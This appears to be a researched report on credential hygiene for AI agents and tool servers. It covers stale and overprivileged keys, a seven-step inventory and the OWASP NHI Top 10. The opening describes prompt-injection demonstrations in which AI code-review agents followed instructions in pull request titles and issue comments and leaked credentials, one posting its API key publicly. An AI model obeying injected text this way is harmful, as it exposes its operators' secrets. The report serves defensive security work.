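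Each agent read text that outsiders can write, such as pull request titles and issue comments, and ran in the same environment as the repository's secrets. Anthropic's security reviewer followed instructions in a pull request title and revealed credentials in its findings or the build log. Google's agent posted its own Gemini API key on a public issue, as ThreatCluster's repost of Guan's article shows. Guan also got past three further layers of protection in GitHub's Copilot agent, including secret scanning and a firewall. That attack required someone to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, while the other two could start automatically.

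All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and blocked one command the attack had used. Google added protective instructions to the prompt, and GitHub called the weakness a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic's reviewer still had more tools than a review requires, though he had not tried a full bypass after the fix.

The API key that Google's agent posted was not stale, because the agent needed it to call the model. The demonstrations do not establish that criminals have used this attack, but the theft at Nx shows that the underlying weakness can cause harm. At Nx, too, a stranger's pull request title reached a process with access to valuable credentials, although an ordinary script ran the command, with no model involved.

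### Were the credentials stale?

The table separates the credentials within each case, because a single attack often involved several.

| Case and credential | Outcome | Stale? | Long-lived? | Overprivileged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: Salesloft's GitHub tokens | Real harm | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Drift: Cloudflare's Salesforce token | Real harm | No, in normal use | Unknown | Probably |
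| Drift: SpyCloud's Salesforce token | Real harm | Apparently | Unknown | Unknown |
| GitHub MCP: the user's GitHub token | Demonstration | No, in normal use | Unknown | Yes |
| Nx: the workflow's GitHub token | Real harm | No, in normal use | No, issued for one run | Yes |
| Nx: the npm publishing token | Real harm | No, in normal use | Probably | No sign of it |
| Nx: victims' tokens and keys | Real harm | Unknown, probably mixed | Unknown, probably mixed | Unknown |
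| Shai-Hulud: npm publishing tokens | Real harm | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Comment and Control: the Gemini API key | Demonstration | No, in normal use | Unknown | Unknown |

Five of the nine entries were in normal use, and only one appears to have been stale. Removing every old credential would have protected SpyCloud from the Drift thief, but not Cloudflare, which still used its chat agent. The Nx team would also still have had a publishing token. These cases do not support the claim that stale credentials drive such breaches.

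Incident reports seldom give a credential's age or the date of its last legitimate use, which makes it hard to tell whether the abused credentials were stale. Cloudflare lists the intruder's actions to the second but does not say when it first connected Drift. Salesloft has not published how many of the stolen tokens belonged to former customers. The website *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise* summarises statements from 31 companies. Many of them report disabling or disconnecting Drift, but a company would do that whether it used Drift every day or had forgotten about it. Companies may also be reluctant to admit that they left an old token in place.

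SpyCloud could be one of many former customers among the roughly 700 organisations, and much of what the Nx malware collected may have been left over from finished projects. But better records would not change the five entries already known to be in normal use. The missing dates make the share of stale credentials uncertain, which is a reason to doubt any confident figure, whether high or low.

Almost 80% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx incident still worked on 29 August, which means nobody had revoked them. They weren't necessarily stale, since many of their owners may have been using them that same week. The tokens needed replacing because they had leaked, and a search for unused credentials would have missed the ones in daily use.

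Stale credentials may matter more in the attacks that follow a theft. The Drift intruder searched the stolen support tickets for keys. People often share a key with a support team to solve a single problem, and the ticket can keep a copy long after the problem is solved. Cloudflare does not say how many of its 104 tokens were still needed, but old tickets are a likely place to find unneeded ones.

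The Nx repository still used an old default setting that gave write access to the token created for each workflow run. Because each run got a new token, a search for old tokens would have missed the problem, and finding it required checking the repository's permissions.

The evidence for excess scope as a cause is somewhat stronger. It clearly contributed to the GitHub MCP demonstration and the Nx theft, and probably to Cloudflare's losses. But nine entries from five well-known cases cannot show how common either fault is. Investigators are drawn to thefts that affect hundreds of companies, and the misuse of one forgotten key at a single company may never be reported. Stale credentials could therefore be more common in breaches than the public cases suggest.

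## Taking inventory, and how common the problem is

A company can learn how old its credentials are and when anyone last needed them before an incident happens, but no single system lists them all, so Maya's company has to search seven kinds of places. It makes sense to start with the agents' settings, which list the services they use, and end with the suppliers, whose copies of the credentials the company can't inspect.

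### Seven places to search

| Step | Where to look | What to collect | What the search won't find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI application settings on each machine | Every tool server and the credential beside it | Logins in the system keychain; tokens for tools that someone already deleted from the file |
| 2 | Environment variables and containers | Keys in shell profiles, `.env` files, startup scripts, container settings and images | Variables that exist only while a job runs |
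| 3 | Code repositories and their history | Keys in current files, old commits and forks | Keys in chat messages and tickets; secrets with no recognizable format |
| 4 | Build systems | Names of stored secrets; default permissions of the token for each run | What each stored secret permits, which only its issuer knows |
| 5 | OAuth grants in hosted services | Applications that staff have authorised, with their scopes | API keys and personal access tokens, which services often list elsewhere |
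| 6 | Cloud accounts | Service accounts, their keys and roles, and dates of last use | Accounts that someone opened separately, perhaps for a trial |
| 7 | Suppliers | Credentials that current and former suppliers hold | Copies that the supplier has forgotten |

The settings files at step one have known names. In mid-2025, according to Winterford and colleagues, Claude Desktop used `claude_desktop_config.json`, Cursor used `mcp.json` and VS Code used `settings.json`. Cursor can also keep a separate file in each project's folder, so searching the home directory isn't enough. One tool may have several credentials. A community-built server for Atlassian's products uses a password if it finds one, a personal access token if it doesn't, and OAuth only if it finds neither, so a developer who switched to OAuth but left the old password in the file is still using the password.

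GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data that the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm stole from 6,943 machines. The data held 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as shell profiles, build output and tool caches. The share of machines with more than ten secrets is about 30% in the report's text, but 44% when calculated from the histogram in the web version, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026).

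At step three, the search has to cover old versions and other people's copies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* that credentials developers had removed from the original repositories remained in more than 50 independent forks. Private repositories need the same search, because GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. Chat and ticket systems need a separate search, because 28% of the incidents in GitGuardian's data occurred entirely outside code and only 4% appeared both in code and outside it.

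A clean report from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill handles credentials safely. In *Skill or Threat?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected four scanners' public reports on a skill that sends voice messages. The skill gives a script an access token as a command-line argument, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. One scanner rated this a high-severity credential risk and blocked the skill. Another passed the skill with a medium-severity finding about missing user warnings, and the other two passed it without mentioning the token.

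About 80% of the risks that Gao and colleagues catalogued across 386 marketplace skills appeared in only one scanner's reports. Some of that disagreement is only about labels, since two scanners may describe the same command differently. The study compares scanner reports, so it doesn't establish how many skills mishandle credentials. The disagreement is still a good reason to run a second scanner and read the evidence behind each finding.

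An inventory should cover build systems as carefully as laptops. In GitGuardian's analysis of the Shai-Hulud data, 59% of the compromised machines were build machines. Besides stored secrets, the inventory should record what the automatic token for each run is allowed to do, because that setting exposed Nx.

The company can compare the lists from steps five and six with the list from step one to find grants and keys that match no tool in any agent's settings. These are good candidates for stale credentials. For example, a search of Maya's laptop won't find the bug tracker connector she removed in June, but the tracker's list of authorised applications still includes the grant. The cloud key from the spring trial should turn up the same way, provided the company knows the trial account exists. Old invoices can help identify such accounts.

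Invoices also help at step seven, since they list suppliers that everyone has forgotten. Suppliers can hold many credentials. GitGuardian's researchers reported that a flaw in Smithery, a service that hosts MCP servers, exposed an overprivileged token. The token gave control of more than 3,000 hosted servers and access to the keys of thousands of customers. GitGuardian also traced 1,834 critical or highly sensitive leaked secrets to developers associated with just 13 consulting firms.

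Some tool suppliers don't last long. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the internet for MCP servers several times in July 2026. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone by the next scan, about three days later. Some may have moved or been briefly offline. But any key a customer had given one of those servers would still work after the server disappeared, and the customer might have nobody left to ask about it.

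### What to record

Each credential needs its own entry, even if several belong to the same account. The entry should identify the credential by the issuer's reference number or the last few characters of the secret. It should not include the full secret, because an inventory of secrets would be the first thing an attacker looked for.

Two of Maya's entries might look like this:

| Field | GitHub token | Cloud key from the trial |
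|---|---|---|
| Owner | Maya | Maya, who has forgotten it |
| Purpose | Fixing builds in the web shop | Database trial, now over |
| Issuer | GitHub | Cloud provider |
| Scope | All forty repositories | Trial database; anything else unknown |
| Created | January | February |
| Last used | Today | April |
| Expiry | None | None |
| Copies | Agent's settings file, shell profile | Shell profile, laptop backup |
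| Used by | Maya's coding agent | No agent needs it, but the coding agent inherits it |

Comparing the GitHub token's purpose with its scope shows that it is overprivileged, and comparing the cloud key's purpose with its expiry shows that it is still valid after its job has ended. The same fields later help the company decide which credentials to fix first.

For a shared tool server, the last row should list every agent that can reach it. The team's chat server would have one credential and many users, which is how caller identity confusion arises.

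Scope and expiry will probably be the hardest fields to fill in. Help Net Security's *Machine identities outnumber humans 109 to 1*, an article on a survey of security leaders, reports that most organisations can explain what their AI agents are for, but far fewer can define what the agents can access or when their permissions are revoked.

### Judging whether a credential is stale

The date of last use is only a clue to whether a credential is stale. An agent may use a key every hour even though the key serves no purpose, and a key needed for a yearly tax report may sit idle for eleven months.

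Many services don't record when a credential was last used, or don't show it to administrators. The service's access logs may show this if they go back far enough. Otherwise someone has to work from the other fields in the inventory and check whether the project still exists, whether the company still pays the supplier, and whether any agent's settings file mentions the tool. If the project has ended and no agent has the tool, the credential is probably stale. If the owner has left and nobody can explain the credential, its status is unknown, and the inventory entry should list who will resolve it and by when.

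Agents make the opposite problem more common, because they can keep a credential in use after it is no longer needed. A host application may start every tool server on its list each morning, and a server may log in to its service as it starts. The service then records a use each day, even if the agent never calls the tool. An access log that shows only logins and requests for basic account details is poor evidence that a credential is needed.

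It's harder to judge whether a token is stale when the agent still calls the tool. Suppose Maya's company buys a new connector for the bug tracker and leaves the old one in place. Both give the agent the same bug reports, and the model sometimes uses the old one, so the old connector's token shows real activity even though the company doesn't need it. Maya could remove the old connector from the agent's settings for a week and see whether any task fails. For a scheduled agent, the better test is to find a person who uses the result. If an agent posts a summary every Monday to a channel that nobody reads, its token is stale even though the agent uses it every week.

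A key's date of last use may also be recent because a scanner tested whether the key works or a thief used it. *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* (Cabra, 2025) lists the reactivation of stale identities among the warning signs that Entro, an identity monitoring vendor, looks for. If a key that nobody remembers suddenly becomes active, the company should investigate before concluding that it needs the key.

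### What the studies measure

None of the main studies counts stale credentials. Researchers count what they can see without asking the owner, such as the type of credential in a setup guide or whether a leaked key still works. They usually can't tell whether anyone needs the key.

Most of the figures also come from companies that sell remedies. Okta and Palo Alto Networks sell identity products, GitGuardian sells secret scanning, and the security company Astrix published its study of MCP servers with a tool for managing the servers' secrets. The counts may be accurate, but these companies gain from making the problem look large, so their headlines need checking against their own numbers.

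Okta's figures for Security Copilot's plugins may rest on a small sample. Winterford and colleagues give shares of 75% for API keys, 20% for passwords and 5% for OAuth, but they don't say how many plugins they counted, and a sample of only twenty could produce those shares. The plugin definitions also can't show how old the customers' keys are or whether anyone still uses them.

In the same study, Winterford and colleagues found that every user of a machine could read the default settings files for Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) had already reported long-term keys in MCP settings files, some of which had the same permissions. Winterford and colleagues checked only three products, so their finding establishes a weakness in those products' defaults at the time but not how many people had keys in the files.

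### Static keys in MCP servers

The most widely repeated figures on agents' credentials come from the Astrix study *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer downloaded the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials each one mentioned. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% used static keys (API keys or personal access tokens), and 8.5% used OAuth.

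Later papers, including Ganesan's, describe the sample as 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. The sample also leans toward popular repositories because Skverer sorted the search results by number of stars.

The bigger uncertainty is that the model could not tell which type of credential 26.4% of the servers used, and the headlines leave this group out. If all these servers used OAuth, its share would be 35%, and if they all used static keys, the static share would be 79%. Either way, static keys were more common than OAuth in this sample. Skverer also calls the static keys long-lived and rarely rotated, which is plausible, but a README can't show a key's age or when someone last replaced it.

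Two later studies tested live servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each an MCP greeting. This confirmed 7,973 servers, and a manual check of 100 found one mistake. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories, and tested 414 servers by calling them.

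| Study | Sample | OAuth | Static keys | No credentials required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files, roughly 3,600 servers | 8.5% | 53% | About 12% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29% | 40.55% |
| Padilla | 414 live remote servers | 8.2% | Not separated | Not separated |

Skverer's figures and those of Zhou and colleagues mostly describe different connections in a tool call, so they conflict less than they appear to. Skverer looked mainly at the credential a server needs for the final service, such as a GitHub token. Zhou and colleagues tested what a host application must present to the server. A server that holds a GitHub token and lets anyone on the internet use it can appear under "static keys" in the first study and "no credentials" in the second.

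Padilla found much less OAuth than Zhou and colleagues did on the same hop. Selection bias is the most likely explanation. Padilla's tests involved calling tools, which is easier on servers that don't require a login, so the 414 servers in the sample probably include too many open ones.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

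### Leaked secrets, and two editions of one report

GitGuardian's 2026 report counts 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits from 2025. Of these, 24,008 different secrets were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of them, or about 9%, worked when GitGuardian tested them.

The 9% is a minimum, because GitGuardian has no way to test many kinds of secret. The MCP total is less than 0.1% of all the secrets it found that year. GitGuardian doesn't say how many MCP files it scanned, so this small share doesn't show that they are safer than other files. Documentation is part of the cause, since GitGuardian found popular setup guides with instructions to put the key directly in the file.

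Articles often mix this edition with the previous one, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* (2025). The two differ even on the same year:

| Figure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| New secrets in 2024 | 23,770,171 | About 21 million |
| New secrets in 2025 | Not covered | 28,649,024 |
| Secrets valid in 2022 that still worked | 70%, in January 2025 | 64%, in January 2026 |

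GitGuardian improved its filter for false alarms and reran it on data back to 2021, which lowered the total for 2024. The 2026 edition of its report uses this lower total to calculate 34% growth from 2024 to 2025. Comparing the 2025 figure in that edition with the 2024 figure in the older one gives 21% instead.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that people leave exposed keys in place. Almost two thirds of the secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked four years later. The figure does not cover every secret leaked that year, although the report's headline suggests it does. The secrets that still worked are leaked and long-lived, but not necessarily stale.

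GitGuardian also reports that long-lived secrets made up 60% of the problems it flagged for customers of its governance product. That is a share of flagged problems, not of all credentials. The published problem categories include leaked and duplicated secrets but not unneeded or overprivileged ones.

For skills, the best count comes from Chen and colleagues. They took a random tenth of a marketplace's 170,226 skills, searched the text and code for signs of credential handling, and ran 3,156 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials. Three reviewers then examined the skills that seemed to leak and confirmed 520, or 3.1% of the sample, of which 83 were malicious. Most of the rest exposed credentials by printing them in debugging messages, which the agent then reads. Only 107 skills, about 0.6% of the sample, had a real credential written into them. The 3.1% therefore mostly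 measures how many skills would leak a user's key, and is a poor measure of how many keys have leaked.

### Rotation and excess access

Surveys can cover things that a scanner can't detect, but the answers depend on what the respondents know. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations saw growth in non-human identities and 73% were deploying agents or automations that need credentials. The survey covered more than 500 security professionals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, and 85% of them were in the United States. SANS sells security training. Sponsors paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis, according to Greene's *SANS 2026 ITDR Report* (2026).

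In the survey, 59% of organisations rotate fewer than half of their machine credentials every 90 days. This figure is safer to quote than the survey's best-known finding, that 92% fail to rotate most of their credentials that often, which the published answers don't support. The 92% appears to be everyone except the 8% who rotate more than three quarters. That group includes the 15% who don't know their rate and about 18% who apparently rotate between half and three quarters, which is most of their credentials. The 59% figure measures how long credentials last, not whether they are needed, since a company can regularly rotate a key that nobody uses.

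Cabra reports rare figures on age and excess access, drawn from 27 million identities in the systems of Entro's customers. In their cloud environments, 7.5% of machine identities were between five and ten years old, and more than 2% of active secrets were over ten years old. Nearly 9% of the AWS identities had more access than they used, and 5.5% had administrator privileges. Cabra suspects that other companies do worse, because Entro's customers already take the problem seriously. That may be true, but it can't be confirmed from this data. The 9% figure also covers all kinds of software on AWS, not only AI agents, and it wouldn't include an agent with a developer's full GitHub access.

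### Why the machine-to-human ratios differ

Reports on this subject often open with the number of machine identities per human identity. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) puts the ratio at over 80:1, Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) at 109:1, and Cabra at 144:1. Ratios as low as 10:1 also circulate, but they are hard to trace to an actual count.

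Much of the spread in these ratios can come from what people count. For example, a company with 100 employees and 1,000 service accounts and authorised applications would have a ratio of 10:1. Including the 4,000 keys and tokens that belong to those accounts would raise it to 50:1. Adding 9,400 certificates and short-lived cloud processes would bring it to 144:1, with no change in the company's security. The number of humans can also vary, depending on whether it includes contractors.

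The methods also differ. CyberArk and Palo Alto Networks surveyed security leaders. The 2026 survey had 2,930 respondents and counted AI agents as machine identities. Entro counted identities in its customers' systems, and its customers probably have more of them than most companies do.

Even one company's figures can be hard to compare from year to year. Entro's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio of machine to human identities at 92:1 in the first half of 2024 and 144:1 a year later, a rise of 56%. Cabra says the number of machine identities grew by 44%. Both figures can be true of the same companies only if their human identities fell by about 8%, so a change in Entro's customers may explain part of the increase.

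## Classifying a finding with the OWASP list for machine identities

Maya's company now has an inventory of each credential's purpose, scope and date of last use. Next it must name what is wrong with each credential, so that whoever fixes it knows which repair to make. OWASP publishes a list for this, the Non-Human Identities Top 10, coded NHI1 to NHI10.

The OWASP list has no separate category for stale credentials, which fall under two of its ten categories depending on whether they are still needed. A credential that nobody needs any more belongs under NHI1, improper offboarding, and the company should delete it. One that is still needed but lasts too long belongs under NHI7, long-lived secrets, and the company should replace it. Confusing the two can break a working system or leave an unneeded credential active.

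### Who made the list

Skverer announced the list in January 2025. Its contributors came from the security companies Astrix, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca. They ranked the risks using data on real breaches, industry reports and their own experience. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* names three breaches involving machine identities that OWASP cites as background: Okta's support system in 2023, and Microsoft and the Internet Archive in 2024.

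The 2025 list was the first edition and seems to be the only one so far. Aembit's *OWASP's Top Security Risks for Non-Human Identities and How to Address Them*, from April 2026, still treats it as current. In September, OWASP (2026) announced a new edition of its separate list for language model applications.

OWASP broadened its definition of improper offboarding in April 2025 (GitHub, *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios*, 2025). Earlier summaries, including Resilient Cyber's, describe a narrower category under the same code.

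### The ten categories

The examples in this table are invented, and most come from Maya's company.

| Code | Name | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHI1 | Improper offboarding | Nobody removed or reassigned an identity when the need ended or the owner left | The cloud key from the spring database trial |
| NHI2 | Secret leakage | People who should not have a secret can read it | A token in a public repository |
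| NHI3 | Vulnerable third-party NHI | An outside tool or supplier has access that an attacker could take over | The bug tracker token that a supplier stores |
| NHI4 | Insecure authentication | The login method is obsolete or weak | A mail tool that uses an app password, which skips the second login step |
| NHI5 | Overprivileged NHI | An identity can do more than its task requires | A token for forty repositories when the agent needs one |
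| NHI6 | Insecure cloud deployment configurations | A build system reaches the cloud through stored keys or careless trust settings | A permanent cloud key written into a build file |
| NHI7 | Long-lived secrets | A secret has no expiry or a distant one | The key behind the nightly sales report |
| NHI8 | Environment isolation | An identity made for testing also works in production | A test agent that can change the live database |
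| NHI9 | NHI reuse | Several applications share one identity | Two agents with the same API key |
| NHI10 | Human use of NHI | A person works through an identity meant for software | An administrator who logs in as the sync job |

One credential can fit several categories. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) uses the Microsoft token that exposed 38 terabytes of data as its example of a long-lived secret. Resilient Cyber lists what is apparently the same token under secret leakage. Both classifications are correct, and the amount of data exposed suggests NHI5 as well. A company should record every category that fits, because each fault needs a separate fix.

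### Improper offboarding is wider than staleness

OWASP defines improper offboarding as the failure to deactivate or remove machine identities properly when they are no longer needed. The revised text on GitHub then describes three ways this comes about:

- A service goes offline and leaves behind an identity that nothing needs, which OWASP calls "stale" or "dormant".
- An owner leaves and nobody takes over the identity, which makes it "orphaned".
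- Someone who has seen a credential leaves, and nobody changes it. OWASP calls this person a "partially offboarded employee".

Only the stale identity is certain to be unneeded. In one of OWASP's examples, the developer of a business-critical application has left, and the team that now owns it doesn't realise that it relies on an access key. Deleting that key would take down the application.

OWASP therefore recommends first checking whether the identity is still required. If it isn't, the company should decommission it. If it is, the company should give it a new owner and rotate any credential the departing person could have seen.

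OWASP also suggests connecting this process to the personnel system, so that a resignation triggers a review. That would not have caught either of Maya's leftover credentials, because she still works at the company. They became stale when the database trial ended and the company dropped the bug tracker connector. The Hacker News includes ended supplier relationships in its description of NHI1. Cloud Security Alliance's *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities* describes another cause, applications that people connect for a single task and then forget. For agents, removing a tool from the agent's settings would be a better trigger. OWASP also recommends periodically checking that each identity is still needed and has an owner, which should catch what the triggers miss.

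The Cloud Security Alliance article also warns that attackers have got in through identities that companies should have removed, citing a breach at Cloudflare that predates the Drift theft. This gives some support to ranking NHI1 highly, even though most of the credentials in the five cases above were in normal use or of unknown status.

### Leaks and outside tools

OWASP's remedies for secret leakage (NHI2) are short-lived credentials, secret managers, automatic scanning and regular rotation. These mostly prevent future leaks or shorten the exposure. If a token is already in a public repository, the company has to replace it, whether or not anyone still needs it.

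A plain-text key in an agent's settings file counts as leaked if the file is on a shared machine where every user can read it. If the file is on Maya's own laptop, where only her programs can read it, the inventory should describe the key as at risk of leaking.

Vulnerable third-party identities (NHI3) are the category closest to the agent tool supply chain. OWASP first discusses code editor extensions, which often have wide access to a developer's machine and the systems it connects to. Resilient Cyber notes that researchers found thousands of malicious Visual Studio Code extensions in 2024, with millions of installations. MCP packages and skills create much the same exposure. NHI3 also covers suppliers that store their customers' tokens. The Hacker News mentions breaches at CircleCI, Okta and GitHub that forced customers to rotate credentials quickly.

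Cloudflare's Drift tokens were an NHI3 finding (vulnerable third-party identity) and probably also NHI5 (overprivileged identity). SpyCloud's were NHI3 and apparently NHI1 (improper offboarding), because the company describes itself as a former customer. The second label matters because Cloudflare could only limit what its chat supplier could reach, while SpyCloud could have withdrawn the access altogether.

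OWASP recommends vetting and limiting outside integrations, monitoring their behavior, and giving them short-lived or regularly rotated credentials. Resilient Cyber considers this hard to do in a large company, which may use hundreds or thousands of hosted applications and have no full list of them.

### Scope, lifetime and sharing

For overprivileged identities (NHI5), OWASP recommends granting the least privilege that works, reviewing permissions regularly, setting limits that nobody can exceed, and granting some access only when it is needed. It concedes that fitting permissions to each identity is difficult and slow.

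Estimates of overprivilege vary widely. Resilient Cyber cites an analysis of hundreds of thousands of cloud identities, 99% of which had too much access. Cabra's figure for AWS identities was nearly 9%. The two analyses presumably used very different thresholds, for instance by counting any unused permission or only large excesses. An auditor who records NHI5 should therefore write down which permissions the task needs and which it doesn't.

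OWASP's main remedies for long-lived secrets (NHI7) are automatic rotation and short-lived credentials. Its examples of this risk include old access tokens that an attacker steals and stolen session cookies that keep a login open.

Reuse (NHI9) happens when several applications share an identity. In Astrix Security's example, two small services use the same API key, so an attacker who breaks into either gets access to both. According to Resilient Cyber, teams share a broad identity because tailoring permissions to every application takes work. The chat server at Maya's company has this fault, because everyone's agent acts through the administrator's token.

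Reuse also hides stale access. If two agents share a key and the company retires one of them, the other keeps using the key, so an inventory would show a recent date of last use and correctly list the key as needed. But the copy in the retired agent's settings file still works, and nobody can disable it without cutting off the other agent. OWASP's remedy, a separate identity for each application and environment, lets the company retire an agent and its access together.

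### NHI1 or NHI7?

The word "stale" causes much of the confusion. OWASP uses it under NHI1 to mean unneeded, but Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* uses it to mean old, giving "stale credentials" that are still valid long after their creation as an example of NHI7. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), an academic taxonomy of machine identity risks, has a single entry for secrets that nobody rotates and that still give access after staff leave or systems shut down. A combined entry is reasonable for describing the danger, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to delete or replace a key.

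A short rule separates the two:

1. Does anyone still need what this credential makes possible? If not, it is NHI1, and the company should remove it.
2. If someone needs it, does it have an owner, and has everyone who left lost the ability to use it? If not, it is still NHI1, but the repair is a new owner and a new secret.
3. If someone needs it and it has no expiry or a distant one, it is NHI7. The company should keep the access and replace the credential with one that expires sooner.

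A needed credential can fail both the second and third tests. If nobody can answer the first question, the category should stay open until the person named in the inventory answers it. The credential's age doesn't answer that question. Leaks (NHI2), outside suppliers (NHI3), scope (NHI5) and sharing (NHI9) need separate checks because these categories can apply to any credential.

| Finding | Still needed? | Category | Repair |
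|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud key from the spring trial | No | NHI1 | Delete the key, and the trial account if nothing else uses it |
| Key for the nightly sales report | Yes | NHI7 | Replace it with one that expires |
| Supplier's token for the dropped bug tracker connector | No | NHI1, NHI3 | Withdraw the supplier's access at the tracker |
| Service account of the ownerless sync job | Yes | NHI1 | Appoint an owner and change any secret that former staff have seen |
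| Maya's GitHub token | Yes | NHI5, NHI7 | Limit it to the web shop and set an expiry date |
| Administrator's token in the shared chat server | Yes | NHI5, NHI9 | Give each agent or user separate, narrower access |

Suppose the company treats the trial key as NHI7 and rotates it. It then has a new key to a project that no longer exists. An audit that looks for credentials older than 90 days would miss the new key, so the mistake makes the problem harder to find. In the opposite mistake, someone sees that the sales report key is three years old, labels it NHI1 and deletes it, and the report fails that night.

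The trial key has no expiry date, so it also meets the definition of NHI7. Adding that label is harmless if the company deletes the key, because a deleted key needs no rotation.

### How OWASP ranked the risks

The codes also show the ranking, with NHI1 at the top. OWASP ranked the entries using four criteria, which Skverer describes in the announcement. OWASP's *ランキング基準*, an unofficial Japanese translation of the page on ranking criteria, adds the scale from 1 to 3.

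| Criterion | What it measures | Assumption | Scores 3, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | How easily an attacker can use the weakness | The organisation already has the weakness, and the attacker has the skills and information to exploit it | Easy, average, hard |
| Impact | How much technical damage could follow | The worst case happens | Severe, moderate, low |
| Prevalence | How widespread the weakness is | Existing protections do not count | Widespread, common, uncommon |
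| Detectability | How difficult it is for the organisation to find the weakness | The organisation has standard monitoring | Hard, average, easy |

The four criteria do not account for the likelihood of a particular attack or the circumstances of a particular organisation. Improper offboarding gets the highest score on all four: it is easy to exploit, widespread, hard to detect and severe in its impact.

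OWASP's ranking page does not give a formula for combining the scores. It refers to the general Risk Rating Methodology, in which OWASP multiplies likelihood by impact. But that method uses sixteen factors on scales up to 9, including the attacker's motive and the damage to a company's reputation. The four criteria look more like those of OWASP's 2017 list for web applications, and OWASP's *Top 10-2017 Note About Risks* (2017) does state its formula:

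risk = (exploitability + prevalence + detectability) ÷ 3 × technical impact

With this formula, improper offboarding would score (3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3 × 3 = 9, the maximum. The NHI project may have combined its scores in another way. Improper offboarding would still rank first, or tie with any other category that had four 3s, under any formula in which a higher score means a higher risk.

The order of the other nine is less informative. The 2017 formula allows only 16 totals, so some of the ten categories could easily tie or differ by a single step on one criterion. A contributor who rated a weakness "common" instead of "widespread" could move it several places.

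Comparing totals across OWASP's lists is also risky, because the older list scores detectability in the opposite direction. OWASP's *Top 10 2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) gives a 3 to weaknesses that are easy to detect, presumably because attackers can find them too, whereas the NHI list gives a 3 to weaknesses that are hard to detect. Injection, the top risk in 2017, scored 8.0. Improper offboarding would score 9 on the NHI scale but only 7 on the 2017 scale, so whether it looks worse than injection depends on which way detectability is scored.

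The assumptions limit what the scores mean for a single key. In its text on improper offboarding, OWASP says that exploitation depends greatly on context. It says that finding the right credentials is simple for an insider or an intruder already moving between systems. A stranger would first have to get hold of Maya's trial key. The worst case for the category includes compromised critical systems, but the trial key may open only sample data. The company has to judge those facts itself when it decides what to fix first.

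### Objections to the list

The contributors ranked a problem that their employers profit from. Astrix, now part of Cisco, built a compliance dashboard on the list and promoted it in the same announcement. OWASP rates improper offboarding "hard" to detect partly because security teams lack effective tools, which some of these companies sell. The rating may still be right, since the previous section's search through seven kinds of places suggests that leftover credentials are hard to find. But an outside check would be stronger evidence than the contributors' agreement with each other.

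The ranking also relies heavily on expert judgment. For its main web application list, OWASP takes eight categories from contributed test data and two from a community survey, according to Socket. The NHI contributors reviewed breach data, but the criteria page gives no counts to support the scores. Better data might not have been available, since a scanner can't determine whether anyone needs a key. OWASP uses a survey for the main list because test data lags behind new threats, and the same reasoning supports some use of judgment here. It supports the choice of ten categories better than their exact order.

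The list also came out before most companies had deployed agents with many tools. Skverer's announcement mentions AI agents, but none of the ten categories is specific to them. NHI10 covers a person who uses a machine's identity, but no category covers an agent that acts under a person's identity, as Maya's agent does all day. An auditor can use the list to classify the token's scope and lifetime, but not the missing attribution in GitHub's log.

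The list has a larger gap when it comes to prompt injection. It is useful in the GitHub MCP demonstration, where an auditor can classify the broad token as NHI5. But in Comment and Control, an auditor using the list might have found nothing wrong beforehand with the key that Google's agent posted, because the fault was that the agent read strangers' text while it had access to the key. In December 2025, OWASP released a separate list for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025).

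In *We are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non-Human Identity Security*, Banerjee (2026), who works for the identity company Saviynt, accepts that the ten problems are real but objects to the whole approach. Banerjee argues that OWASP still treats machine identities as accounts to list, rotate and review. In the 2026 attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, intruders stole credentials from running build jobs and used them within minutes. No dormant account was involved, and such credentials may disappear before anyone can inventory them. Banerjee wants companies to monitor where software is using its authority at each moment and cut off access when its behaviour changes.

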